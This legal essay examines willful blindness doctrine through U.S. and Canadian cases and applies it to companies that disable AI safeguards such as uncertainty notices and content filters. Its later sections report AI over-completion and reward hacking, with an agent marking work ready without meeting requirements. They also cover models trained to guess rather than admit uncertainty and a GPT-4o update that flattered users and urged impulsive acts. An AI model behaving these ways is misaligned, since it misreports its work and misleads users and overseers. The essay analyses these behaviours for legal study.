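# Willful blindness and the liability of companies that disable AI safeguards

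## Mental states, companies and AI safeguards

Willful blindness, also called deliberate ignorance, is a legal rule that lets a court treat someone as having known a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately acted to avoid confirming it. The textbook example is a courier who carries a sealed suitcase over a border for a suspiciously large fee and never looks inside. Companies that run AI systems raise a newer version of the problem because they can turn off the parts of a system that would alert them or their customers when something is wrong.

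In a hypothetical case, an online camping retailer answers customers' questions with a chatbot that runs on a language model licensed from another company. When an answer rests on weak evidence, the chat window shows the notice "I am not sure about this." The sales team finds that customers who see the notice buy less, so the retailer turns it off. A few weeks later, a customer asks whether a certain gas heater is safe to run overnight in a closed van. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, without the notice that would previously have appeared, and carbon monoxide from the heater poisons the customer.

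Nobody at the retailer wanted this, and perhaps nobody there knew that the model gave wrong answers about heaters. But the retailer had a device that marked doubtful answers, and it switched it off for money. Can a court treat the retailer as if it had known?

The motive, at least, is realistic. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged answers such as "I'm not sure ..." lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers than confident wording did, without improving accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) also addresses the product argument that users like decisive replies and may take constant hedging for incompetence. The paper's answer is that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest.

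The same research gives the retailer a decent excuse. A notice that puts people off right and wrong answers alike isn't much of a safeguard. Repeated warnings tire people, as *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) points out in a discussion of navigation assistants, and can reduce trust in reliable answers. Wording also matters a great deal, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), so a notice that fails in one form may work in another. A company can therefore have good reasons to drop a notice. But the retailer couldn't learn from its sales figures whether this notice appeared mostly on wrong answers. It could have found out by checking a sample of flagged answers against the product manuals. If it didn't, its reason for not checking bears on whether it was willfully blind.

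A change like the retailer's has happened across the industry, though nobody outside the companies knows why. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive language models 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted the answers that included an explicit statement that the model was no substitute for a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure rests on a single model, and the tests used the programming interface, so they miss any warning that a consumer app adds on screen. The researchers could not determine which design changes caused the fall. In separate tests on medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, which fits an innocent explanation (better models need less hedging) about as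 well as a commercial one.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, and they rank states of mind by how much blame each deserves. The usual American ranking is purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. It comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962 that is not itself law. Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* that many states have copied the Code in whole or in part. Federal courts consult it because federal criminal statutes have no uniform definitions of these terms. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* lists the four mental states in the same order. Strict liability ranks below them because it applies regardless of state of mind.

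The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the four mental states with a drinking glass on a crowded rooftop. The table adds the retailer's notice and a bottom row for strict liability.

| Mental state | Meaning | The glass | The notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | A patron throws the glass at a rival fan in the street, hoping to hit him | A manager removes the notice so that customers will get hurt |
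| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result, wanted or not | A patron drops the glass on a crowd, all but sure that it will hit someone | A manager removes the notice, all but sure that a customer will get hurt |
| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it anyway | A patron leaves the glass on the ledge, aware that it may well fall on someone | A manager reads that the model often gets heaters wrong, and removes the notice anyway |
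| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | A patron leaves the glass on the ledge without a thought | Nobody considers what the notice was for |
| Strict liability | No mental state needed | The patron's thoughts make no difference | The retailer's reasons make no difference |

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a statute that requires a less culpable one. A reckless person is aware of the risk, while a negligent person is unaware of it but should have noticed. Under the Code, recklessness and negligence also both require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil lawsuit.

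Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of it, but knows a result only if they are practically certain that it will follow. The retailer might know that some of its model's answers are wrong without being practically certain that anyone will end up in hospital. The Code accepts awareness of a "high probability" in place of knowledge only for the existence of a particular fact. Liability can therefore depend on whether a crime requires knowledge of a fact or of a result.

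A defendant's mental state matters mostly because serious crimes tend to require knowledge. When a federal criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, courts presume that it requires one, and according to Foster that typically means at least knowledge of certain elements of the offense. The Model Penal Code sets a lower default, recklessness. Federal crimes of negligence, such as some water pollution offenses, are uncommon. Strict liability applies mainly to "public welfare" offenses involving things like explosives and toxic substances, whose dangers put anyone who handles them on notice that regulation is likely.

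Whether a defendant acted knowingly or only recklessly can change the outcome of a case. In *Borden*, the Supreme Court held that a crime that requires only recklessness is not a "violent felony" under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a federal statute that lengthens sentences for repeat offenders caught with guns (American Law Institute, 2021). Willful blindness is attractive to prosecutors because it lets them meet a knowledge requirement without direct proof that the defendant knew.

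Even recklessness is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford. If jurors would not find recklessness on that theory, a prosecutor who must prove *knowledge* against a company with a misbehaving chatbot will have a difficult case.

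### Criminal and civil liability

In a criminal case, the government prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Punishments range from fines to prison and, in rare cases, death. Nobody can imprison a company, so a conviction would mean a fine for the retailer and the consequences of a criminal record, though its managers could face prison for their own crimes. In a civil case, the injured person usually sues, normally for money, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Regulators and state attorneys general also bring civil cases, seeking penalties or an order to stop the conduct.

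Most civil claims do not require knowledge. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe the objective standards civil law uses instead. Negligence law compares what people did with what a reasonable person would have done. Contract law interprets a party's intentions as a reasonable outsider would. Product law examines the product's design and warnings. Ayres and Balkin want courts to rely on such standards for AI, because a program has no intentions of the human kind, and a rule that depends on intention might leave no one liable. Companies would then owe reasonable care in training, testing and filtering their models, regardless of what anyone there was thinking.

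This helps the customer in the van, whose negligence claim against the retailer needs no proof that anybody knew about the heater answers. A lawyer with that claim available might never mention willful blindness. The rule matters mainly in criminal cases and in the minority of civil claims that require *scienter*, meaning knowledge or intent. Fraud is the familiar example. Ayres and Balkin discuss another, defamation of a public figure, where the plaintiff must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

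The worry about an AI model's lack of intentions has less force when people disable a safeguard, because those people acted intentionally. They had a reason, they probably wrote it down, and a court can ask what they believed at the time.

### A company has no mind

But those people are not the company. In a 1915 English shipping case, in a passage that the Solicitors Journal reprints, Viscount Haldane said, "A corporation is an abstraction. It has no mind of its own". Lord Reid made the same point in the House of Lords in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). Unlike a living person, he said, a corporation has no mind that can know, intend or be negligent and no hands to carry out what it intends, so it must act through living people.

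When a crime requires knowledge and the defendant is a company, the court has to attribute to the company the knowledge of someone who works there. Attribution rules determine whose knowledge counts, and they differ a lot between legal systems. The retailer example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an analyst saw that the notice tended to appear on wrong answers, a sales manager saw only that it cost money, and an engineer who knew neither fact changed the setting. Each might truthfully deny knowing that the change was dangerous.

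### Developers and deployers

The retailer didn't build the model that gave the heater answer, so two companies were involved, and they control different things. The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model. The *deployer* is the company that uses the model in its business or offers it to users. One company can be both, as when a laboratory runs its own chatbot. There can also be more than two companies. Ayres and Balkin describe one company that pretrains a model, another that fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower job) and another that offers it to the public.

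Statutes distinguish developers from deployers in slightly different ways. The EU's AI Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Colorado General Assembly's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It counts as a developer anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a tool so that it becomes one of these, so a deployer can become a developer by modifying a tool in this way. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

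The developer controls training, which affects how readily a model expresses uncertainty. Training can also leave a model with a habit of over-completion, which means answering or reporting success when it should stop, ask or report failure. A deployer can change this only if the developer permits fine-tuning. The deployer usually writes the system instructions, the standing text that a model receives before the customer's question, and can easily add a line such as "always give a definite answer". Each company can log the traffic that passes through its own computers and decide whether anyone reads the logs. The deployer nearly always controls the interface, meaning what the customer sees on the screen.

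AI providers and deployers share control over filters, as Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for building on AI models, illustrates. Foundry's default filters check both a customer's message and the model's answer. For AI agents, which take actions through other software, the filters can also check each proposed action and its result. A deployer can build its own set of filters and choose how severe content must be before the system flags it. Only customers who apply through a form and get Microsoft's approval may turn off detection of violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content altogether. Smaller changes are much easier. For example, a deployer can override the filter settings for one request by adding a line to the code that sends it.

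These details matter as evidence. An application form shows that somebody at the deployer wanted a protection removed and asked for it, while a change to a line of code may be recorded only in a change history. The retailer's notice might have appeared because the developer trained the model to express doubt, because the retailer asked for the phrase in its system instructions, or because the chat window added it whenever a confidence score fell below some threshold. A lawyer for the customer would need to find out which, to learn whose employees made the decision and what records they left.

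### Warning and blocking safeguards

There are two kinds of safeguards. A *warning safeguard*, such as a monitor, a log, a pre-release test or a display of uncertainty, tells people about a problem. A *blocking safeguard*, such as a refusal, a filter, a required human approval or an automatic brake, prevents an action. The retailer's notice is a warning safeguard. If the system had declined to answer questions about gas heaters and sent the customer to a human, that would have been a blocking safeguard.

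This division is a tool for analysis, not a legal category, so a judge would not ask which kind of safeguard a company had disabled. Product liability law makes a similar distinction by treating a bad design and a missing warning as separate defects. Ayres and Balkin stress that a warning does not excuse a company from taking reasonable care in the design, so under their approach a notice would not have excused the retailer for a dangerous chatbot.

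Engineers already build the two functions as separate settings. In Foundry, a deployer can set some filters on a model to "annotate", which reports a problem and lets the text through, or to "annotate and block", which reports it and stops the text. One of these filters checks "groundedness", roughly whether the source documents support the answer. In annotate mode, it returns the exact text that looks unsupported, and the deployer's software then determines whether the customer is told. That is very close to the retailer's notice. One safeguard can also do both jobs. The "annotate and block" setting does, and so does a human approval step, which holds up an action and tells the approver about it.

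When a company turns off a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, those actions can go ahead, but the company may know as much as it did before. If it already knew of the danger, a prosecutor does not need to prove willful blindness. Turning off a safeguard that warns of danger keeps someone from learning about it, which at least resembles a courier's choice not to open the suitcase.

But it matters who loses the information. The retailer's notice was for customers. If the system kept logging the model's uncertainty after the retailer removed the notice, the retailer withheld that information from customers but could still see it, which looks more like concealment than blindness. If the retailer also stopped the logging because nobody there wanted to see how often the model was unsure, it kept itself from knowing as well.

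## The legal test for willful blindness

A company that stops its own logging because nobody there wants to see the results has chosen ignorance. People often do this for harmless reasons, and courts treat only some of them as if they knew. English judges began working out when to do so in the 1860s. A classic example is an innkeeper who stays out of his own back room to avoid seeing the gambling he believes is going on there. The modern American test requires a strong belief that a fact exists and deliberate avoidance of confirming it, two elements that the U.S. Supreme Court first combined in 2011.

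### The hidden compartment

The best-known American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the federal appeals court for the western states. A man in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, then offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend said that it "didn't sound right" and refused. Jewell took the job, although he thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He checked the glove compartment, under the front seat and the trunk, found nothing, and concluded that the border officers wouldn't find anything either. He also saw a secret compartment in the trunk and didn't try to open it. It held 110 pounds of marijuana. (Some of these details come from a judge who retold the story in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007).)

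The drug statutes required Jewell to have acted "knowingly", and he testified that he did not know about the marijuana. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if they believed him, as long as his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him, and the appeals court affirmed over four dissents.

The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than absolutely certain of. They also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would become a defense that drug traffickers would exploit.

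Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, pointed out in dissent that the instruction required a purpose to avoid the truth but did not say how strongly Jewell had to suspect it. He gave the example of a mother on vacation in Mexico who hands her child a gift-wrapped package, which the child decides to take home without finding out what is inside. The child has a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth but is completely innocent. Kennedy thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell on the evidence at trial, but he wanted the jury to hear the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge in place of the instruction it was given.

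### The Model Penal Code's version

Section 2.02(7) of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code applies when a crime requires knowledge that a particular fact exists. Someone who is aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists counts as knowing it, except where that person really thinks the fact isn't so. The Delaware Code's *§ 255. Knowledge of high probability* (2025) contains the same rule almost word for word.

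The Model Penal Code's drafters meant section 2.02(7) to cover what British writers called willful blindness or connivance, as Marcus explains in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*. But the section doesn't require a person to avoid learning the truth, so Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, thinks it "highly misleading" to call it a version of the doctrine. Under the Code, a courier who thinks a suitcase very probably holds drugs "knows" about the drugs, even if he has no way of opening it.

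The Jewell jury had to find that the defendant avoided learning the truth, but it didn't have to find any particular level of suspicion. The Code instead requires a high level of suspicion, whether or not the defendant avoided learning more.

### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court required both in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent dispute between appliance makers. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad.

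Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote an opinion letter stating that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998 and later sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe. A company that sells a patented invention without permission infringes whether or not it knows about the patent, so Sunbeam's state of mind didn't matter. The Supreme Court later held that inducement, however, requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of its patent before Sunbeam told it about the lawsuit in April 1998, but a jury still found for SEB. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld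 the verdict on the ground that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent.

Eight justices rejected that standard and upheld the verdict under a stricter one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the appeals courts, for all their differences in wording, appeared to agree on two requirements:

1. A willfully blind person has to "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists".
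2. That person also has to "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The evidence on the first point was mostly about how much Pentalpha admired SEB's fryer. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, testified that the company had done market research and gathered as much information as possible. Sales of SEB's fryer were growing, and Pentalpha copied all the working parts, which showed that it considered the technology advanced and valuable. A jury could infer that Sham thought someone had very probably patented it.

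On the second point, Sham was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually don't carry U.S. markings, and he copied one of those products. It was more damaging that he hid the copying from his own lawyer. The justices could think of no motive for this except to create "a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with the information, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

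The silence also helps prove the belief, because someone who expects a patent search to find nothing has little reason to hide the most useful lead from the person doing it.

The Federal Circuit's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", fell short on both requirements. A known risk can be far below a high probability. And a person can be indifferent without doing anything, whereas the new test requires what Alito called "active efforts" to avoid knowing. In his view, someone who meets both requirements comes very close to having real knowledge of the facts that matter.

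The second requirement was the bigger change. Few if any courts had required a separate showing of deliberate actions, according to a commentary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The decision was also the first in which the Supreme Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the decision potentially set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

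### One fryer, five states of mind

The fryer facts, slightly altered, show where willful blindness stops and the lesser mental states begin.

Suppose the lawyer finds SEB's patent and tells Sham that the fryer infringes it. If Sham ships the fryers anyway, he does so with actual knowledge of the infringement. In the real case, he believed a patent very likely existed and withheld the fact that would have led his lawyer to it, so he was willfully blind.

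Now suppose Sham thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that an American patent covers the fryer. Sunbeam wants its order quickly, so he ships without a search. He is reckless if that risk is substantial and unjustified, because he knows about it and takes it. But he doesn't believe a patent is highly probable, and he hasn't taken any step to avoid finding out.

If the exporter never thinks about patents because the fryer he bought had no patent markings, he is at most negligent. A careful exporter would have known that the fryer could be patented even without markings. If he tells the lawyer everything and believes the lawyer's opinion that the fryer infringes no patents, he probably isn't even negligent.

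SEB would win its inducement claim against the first two Shams and lose against the other three. It might also have won against the reckless Sham under the Federal Circuit's standard.

The test is harder to apply if Sham is 90% sure that a patent exists but never orders a search. He has the required belief but has taken no step to avoid confirming it, unless not asking counts as a step.

### Whether failing to ask is enough

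The words "deliberate actions" and "active efforts" suggest that failing to investigate isn't enough. Yet a footnote in the same opinion, listing appeals courts that supposedly agree with the test, includes an Eighth Circuit decision that treated a person who "intentionally failed to investigate" as deliberately ignorant. The justices did not explain how to reconcile that decision with the test's wording. Jewell himself would be a borderline case, because he didn't open the secret compartment.

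Lower courts have disagreed about whether a purely mental effort to avoid knowledge is enough. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in 2006 that "psychological avoidance", meaning cutting off one's normal curiosity by an effort of will, can be enough. The judges admitted that nobody can look into a defendant's mind and tell an effort not to wonder from a simple lack of curiosity.

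The same court was much more skeptical in 2015. Midpage's *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), a summary of the case, describes a former people smuggler who moved cash to Mexico for others. Macias testified that he thought the cash came from human smuggling, and he never asked. It came from drugs. A jury convicted him of a drug conspiracy after the trial judge gave an instruction on willful blindness, known as an "ostrich" instruction. The appeals court ordered a new trial. According to ISBA's *U.S. v. Macias* (2015), a bar association's summary, the court held that such an instruction requires evidence that the defendant did something to shield himself from the truth. The judge who wrote the opinion mocked the language about willed incuriosity as "judge playing psychologist" and admitted he had used it himself.

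A year later, a panel of the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could reasonably treat a defendant's failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered the defendant, Galvez-Machado, $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van where people talked audibly about unloading marijuana, and arrived at a deserted beach at midnight. The decision is not binding precedent.

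These outcomes are easier to reconcile than the language used to explain them. Macias had another explanation for the money and, as the court saw it, no need to know where it came from. Galvez-Machado was sitting in a van where people were discussing marijuana. The court in *Macias* also said that in some circumstances a failure to ask is unnatural, even "a violation of duty", and perhaps then equals evasive action. A person whose job is to ask would therefore be at greater legal risk than a courier. Simons still finds it troubling that a decision not to ask questions could satisfy the second requirement on its own.

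This is much less of a problem for prosecutors in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985) that a person is willfully blind if they realize they need to inquire but decline to because they do not want to know the truth. In *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), which concerned a man who drove a group to the place where some of them raped and killed a teenage girl, the court confirmed that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge wherever a crime requires it. A Sham who is nine-tenths certain and never orders a search would fit the Canadian rule fairly easily, if he skipped the search to avoid knowing.

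### How high a probability

No American court has put a number on "high probability". Simons argues that the Code's drafters must have meant more than 50%. Simons points out that they used a lower standard, "substantial" risk, for recklessness, and that their commentary described an Ohio definition, which required only that a fact be "probable", as broader than their own. Simons doubts that most judges who use the phrase "high probability" realize how demanding the drafters meant it to be.

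The Code's exception for a person who actually believes that the fact doesn't exist makes it more important to settle what probability counts as high. Someone who puts the chance of drugs in a package at 70% can hardly also believe that there are none, so the exception almost never applies at that level. It can apply at 40%, but the results are odd. Simons imagines two people who both put the chance at 40% and avoid finding out. One believes the package is clean, and the other hasn't made up his mind. If 40% counts as a high probability, the exception lets the first go free, while the second is treated as knowingly possessing drugs.

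Alito's two-part test doesn't mention the exception. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, that court's current model instruction for juries, keeps it.

### Whether the motive matters

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson, with her mother among the passengers, when Border Patrol agents stopped her at a checkpoint. They found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed among dryer sheets. Heredia had noticed a detergent smell before the trip and didn't believe her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. Heredia admitted that she had suspected drugs, but claimed she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when she could no longer safely pull over.

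She argued that the jury should have had to find that she avoided the truth in order to have a defense if the police caught her. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld her conviction. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the majority that the word "deliberately" already protects people who act under coercion or in an emergency, because their choice isn't deliberate. He reasoned that any other innocent motive makes no difference, because the rule identifies people who have enough information to count as knowing, and their reason for not confirming the truth doesn't change how much information they had.

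Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule made criminals of far too many people. FedEx must realize that some packages contain drugs, but it accepts them unopened to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, FedEx would apparently be guilty of a felony, and so would anyone who drives an aging hippie mother to Thanksgiving without searching her suitcase. Kleinfeld also pointed out that if prosecutors had charged the aunt and called Heredia as a witness, her suspicion would not have been enough to let her testify that there was marijuana in the car, yet it was enough to convict her of knowing about it.

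Kozinski answered the FedEx example with the first requirement rather than the second. A tiny percentage of bad packages doesn't create a high probability that any *particular* package is bad. But a carrier that does nothing about a package leaking white powder may be liable. His answer seems right about FedEx, and it matters for any company that handles things in bulk and knows only its overall error rate. It doesn't help with the mother's suitcase, where the suspicion is about one bag.

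Courts disagree about whether willful blindness requires a motive to escape liability. Simons counts the First and Eleventh Circuits among those that appear to require one. The Supreme Court's test does not include a motive, though the justices relied heavily on Sham's wish for deniability when they applied it. A retailer that removed a warning from its chatbot to raise sales, with no thought of lawsuits, would therefore have a much better defense in the First or Eleventh Circuit than in the Ninth, which does not require the motive.

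Simons would narrow the doctrine by requiring a culpable reason for not investigating, though not necessarily that one. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whom Simons cites, gives the example of a doctor who has doubts about whether a patient is reselling prescribed drugs but, out of professional obligation, doesn't investigate. It would be strange to treat that doctor as a knowing participant in drug dealing.

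### What the rule cannot supply

Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge of a fact. It is less settled whether it can also substitute for intent, but there are good arguments that it can't. Judge Susan Graber, dissenting in *Heredia*, observed that if willful blindness is a different state of mind from knowledge, it is "at least one step removed from intention". Under the Model Penal Code, knowledge ranks below purpose and can't satisfy a requirement of purpose, and section 2.02(7) applies only to knowledge. A person can avoid learning what a package contains without wanting it to contain anything in particular.

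To be guilty of helping with a crime, a person must know what the main offender intends and must also act for the purpose of helping. In *Briscoe*, the Canadian court allowed willful blindness to substitute for that knowledge, but not for the purpose. *Global-Tech* used the doctrine in a similar way. Pentalpha plainly knew that its customers were selling fryers in the United States, which was enough to show that it meant them to do so. Willful blindness was needed only to establish that Pentalpha knew those sales infringed a patent.

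Some statutes use "willfully" in place of "knowingly". Under the Code, knowing conduct satisfies a requirement of willfulness unless the statute was clearly meant to require more. Willful blindness can therefore satisfy some requirements that sound as if they demand intent.

Simons writes that the doctrine could in theory also cover knowledge of a result, such as knowledge that one's conduct will cause a death, but that courts haven't used it that way. Simons mentions an arsonist who turns off the video feed from a house she is about to burn because she doesn't want to know whether someone inside is likely to die. A prosecutor who wanted to charge her with more than recklessness would turn to "extreme indifference" murder, which requires neither purpose nor knowledge.

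### Whether the willfully blind are as guilty as those who know

The court in *Jewell* asserted that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, and the Supreme Court repeated this claim in *Global-Tech* as the "traditional rationale" for the doctrine. Philosophers of criminal law have had to argue for the claim, because there is an obvious reason to think it false.

Suppose two couriers carry identical packages of drugs. One is almost certain that her package contains drugs, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Most people would blame the first more, since she was willing to act despite a much greater risk of doing wrong. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch generalizes this into the principle that if two people commit the same crime and differ only in how confident they are of the incriminating fact, the more confident one is more culpable. A willfully blind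 courier is less confident than one who knows, so if they are equally culpable, something else about the blind courier must add to her culpability.

Simons argues that willful blindness is recklessness plus a bad motive for not finding out, and that the motive makes it as culpable as knowledge. Simons has also proposed asking whether a courier who avoided learning what was in a package would have carried it even if she had known. Gideon Yaffe argues that skipping an inquiry sometimes shows as much disregard for other people as acting with knowledge does. For Sarch, the element added to recklessness is a breach of the duty to inform oneself before acting.

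On each of these accounts, some willfully blind people are as culpable as those who know, but not everyone who meets the two-part test is. Sarch gives the example of a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would deny a large number of others an immediate benefit. The decision may be wrong, but it is "nearly justified", and the manufacturer is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing it will severely harm those patients.

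Douglas Husak and Craig Callender reached a similar conclusion in 1994. They define people as willfully ignorant only if they have good reason for their suspicion, pass up a quick, ordinary and reliable way to check it, and want to stay ignorant to escape blame. They argue that even people who meet this definition are sometimes less culpable than those who know, though sometimes more, and that the law should generally punish them less.

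Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, and he drew on this disagreement. He thought it was not obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and that legislators should decide the question. His main objection didn't depend on the answer. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and judges should not extend a statute to a different state of mind because they find it equally blameworthy. He added that equal blame is a reason for equal punishment, but that punishment has no place in patent law, whose purpose is to promote invention.

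The *Jewell* majority had already replied that the point about statutes assumes "knowingly" means positive knowledge, which is what the two sides dispute. Graber answered persuasively that Congress has written "knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe" into other criminal statutes, so it can require less than knowledge when it wants to. Kozinski responded that those phrases set a lower, objective standard based on what a reasonable person would have believed, so they are little help in deciding what "knowingly" covers. On patents, Alito could not see why the progress of science required protecting people who take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of other people's rights.

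Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because the facts that prove willful blindness usually help to prove actual knowledge too. Graber gave the example of a husband who comes home at 1 a.m. every Friday with lipstick on his shirt and won't say where he has been. His wife "knows" about the affair even if she refuses to check, and a sensible jury will reason the same way about a drug courier. This argument is persuasive in many cases, probably including Pentalpha's. The *Jewell* majority replied that many couriers can truthfully say they do not know what they are carrying. If the law required positive knowledge, a jury could convict them only by mistaking the facts or ignoring the law.

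Under *Heredia*, prosecutors can argue that the defendant knew and, in case the jury isn't convinced, that the defendant deliberately avoided finding out.

After researching hundreds of recent cases, Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but distrusts how it works in practice. Judges rarely define "high probability", often fail to tell jurors that recklessness is not enough, and almost never reverse a conviction when they find an error in the instruction. Simons would prefer that courts suspend the doctrine until experiments show that jurors can apply it accurately. Some scholars would drop the doctrine and openly make recklessness the standard, as Christopher Sherrin has proposed for Canada. American judges would struggle to make that change on their own, because Congress rarely uses the word "recklessness" in federal criminal statutes.

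## Training and settings that favor completion over stated uncertainty

Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness depends on what a person believed and what that person did to avoid finding out. At an AI company, the evidence on both points comes mostly from ordinary engineering decisions, such as how to score a test, whose ratings to train on and what to write in a model's instructions. The same decisions can cause over-completion. *Why do models task game* includes an example, a test in which a coding agent has to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds and still look right. The automatic check before review covers neither requirement, so the agent can mark its work ready without meeting them.

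### Why guessing pays

In pretraining, the first of two broad training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage leads to some false statements even if the text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

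Post-training is supposed to fix this, and a developer could use it to teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual scoring discourages that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose the camping retailer's model has a 30% chance of being right about a heater. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

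Now suppose each wrong answer costs three points. The guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model scores better by abstaining. The break-even point is 75%, where the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so a tester who wants answers only above 90% should deduct nine points for an error. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the later journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

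A model can learn to guess without calculating that guessing scores better, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Developers also use similar scores to choose which version to release. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" might still score below an answer containing factual errors. In SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, admitting uncertainty gets the same failing score as submitting a broken patch.

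OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model first.

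OpenAI wrote on the same page that such scoreboards motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". After that, a developer can hardly claim that nobody in the field had thought of the problem, but knowing why models guess is very different from knowing that a particular answer is wrong.

Post-training can also damage a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames scoring that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The equivalent problem for agents is reward hacking, in which an agent learns to pass a check without doing the work. This can happen because developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent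 it.

### The GPT-4o update

Rewards can also come from customers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

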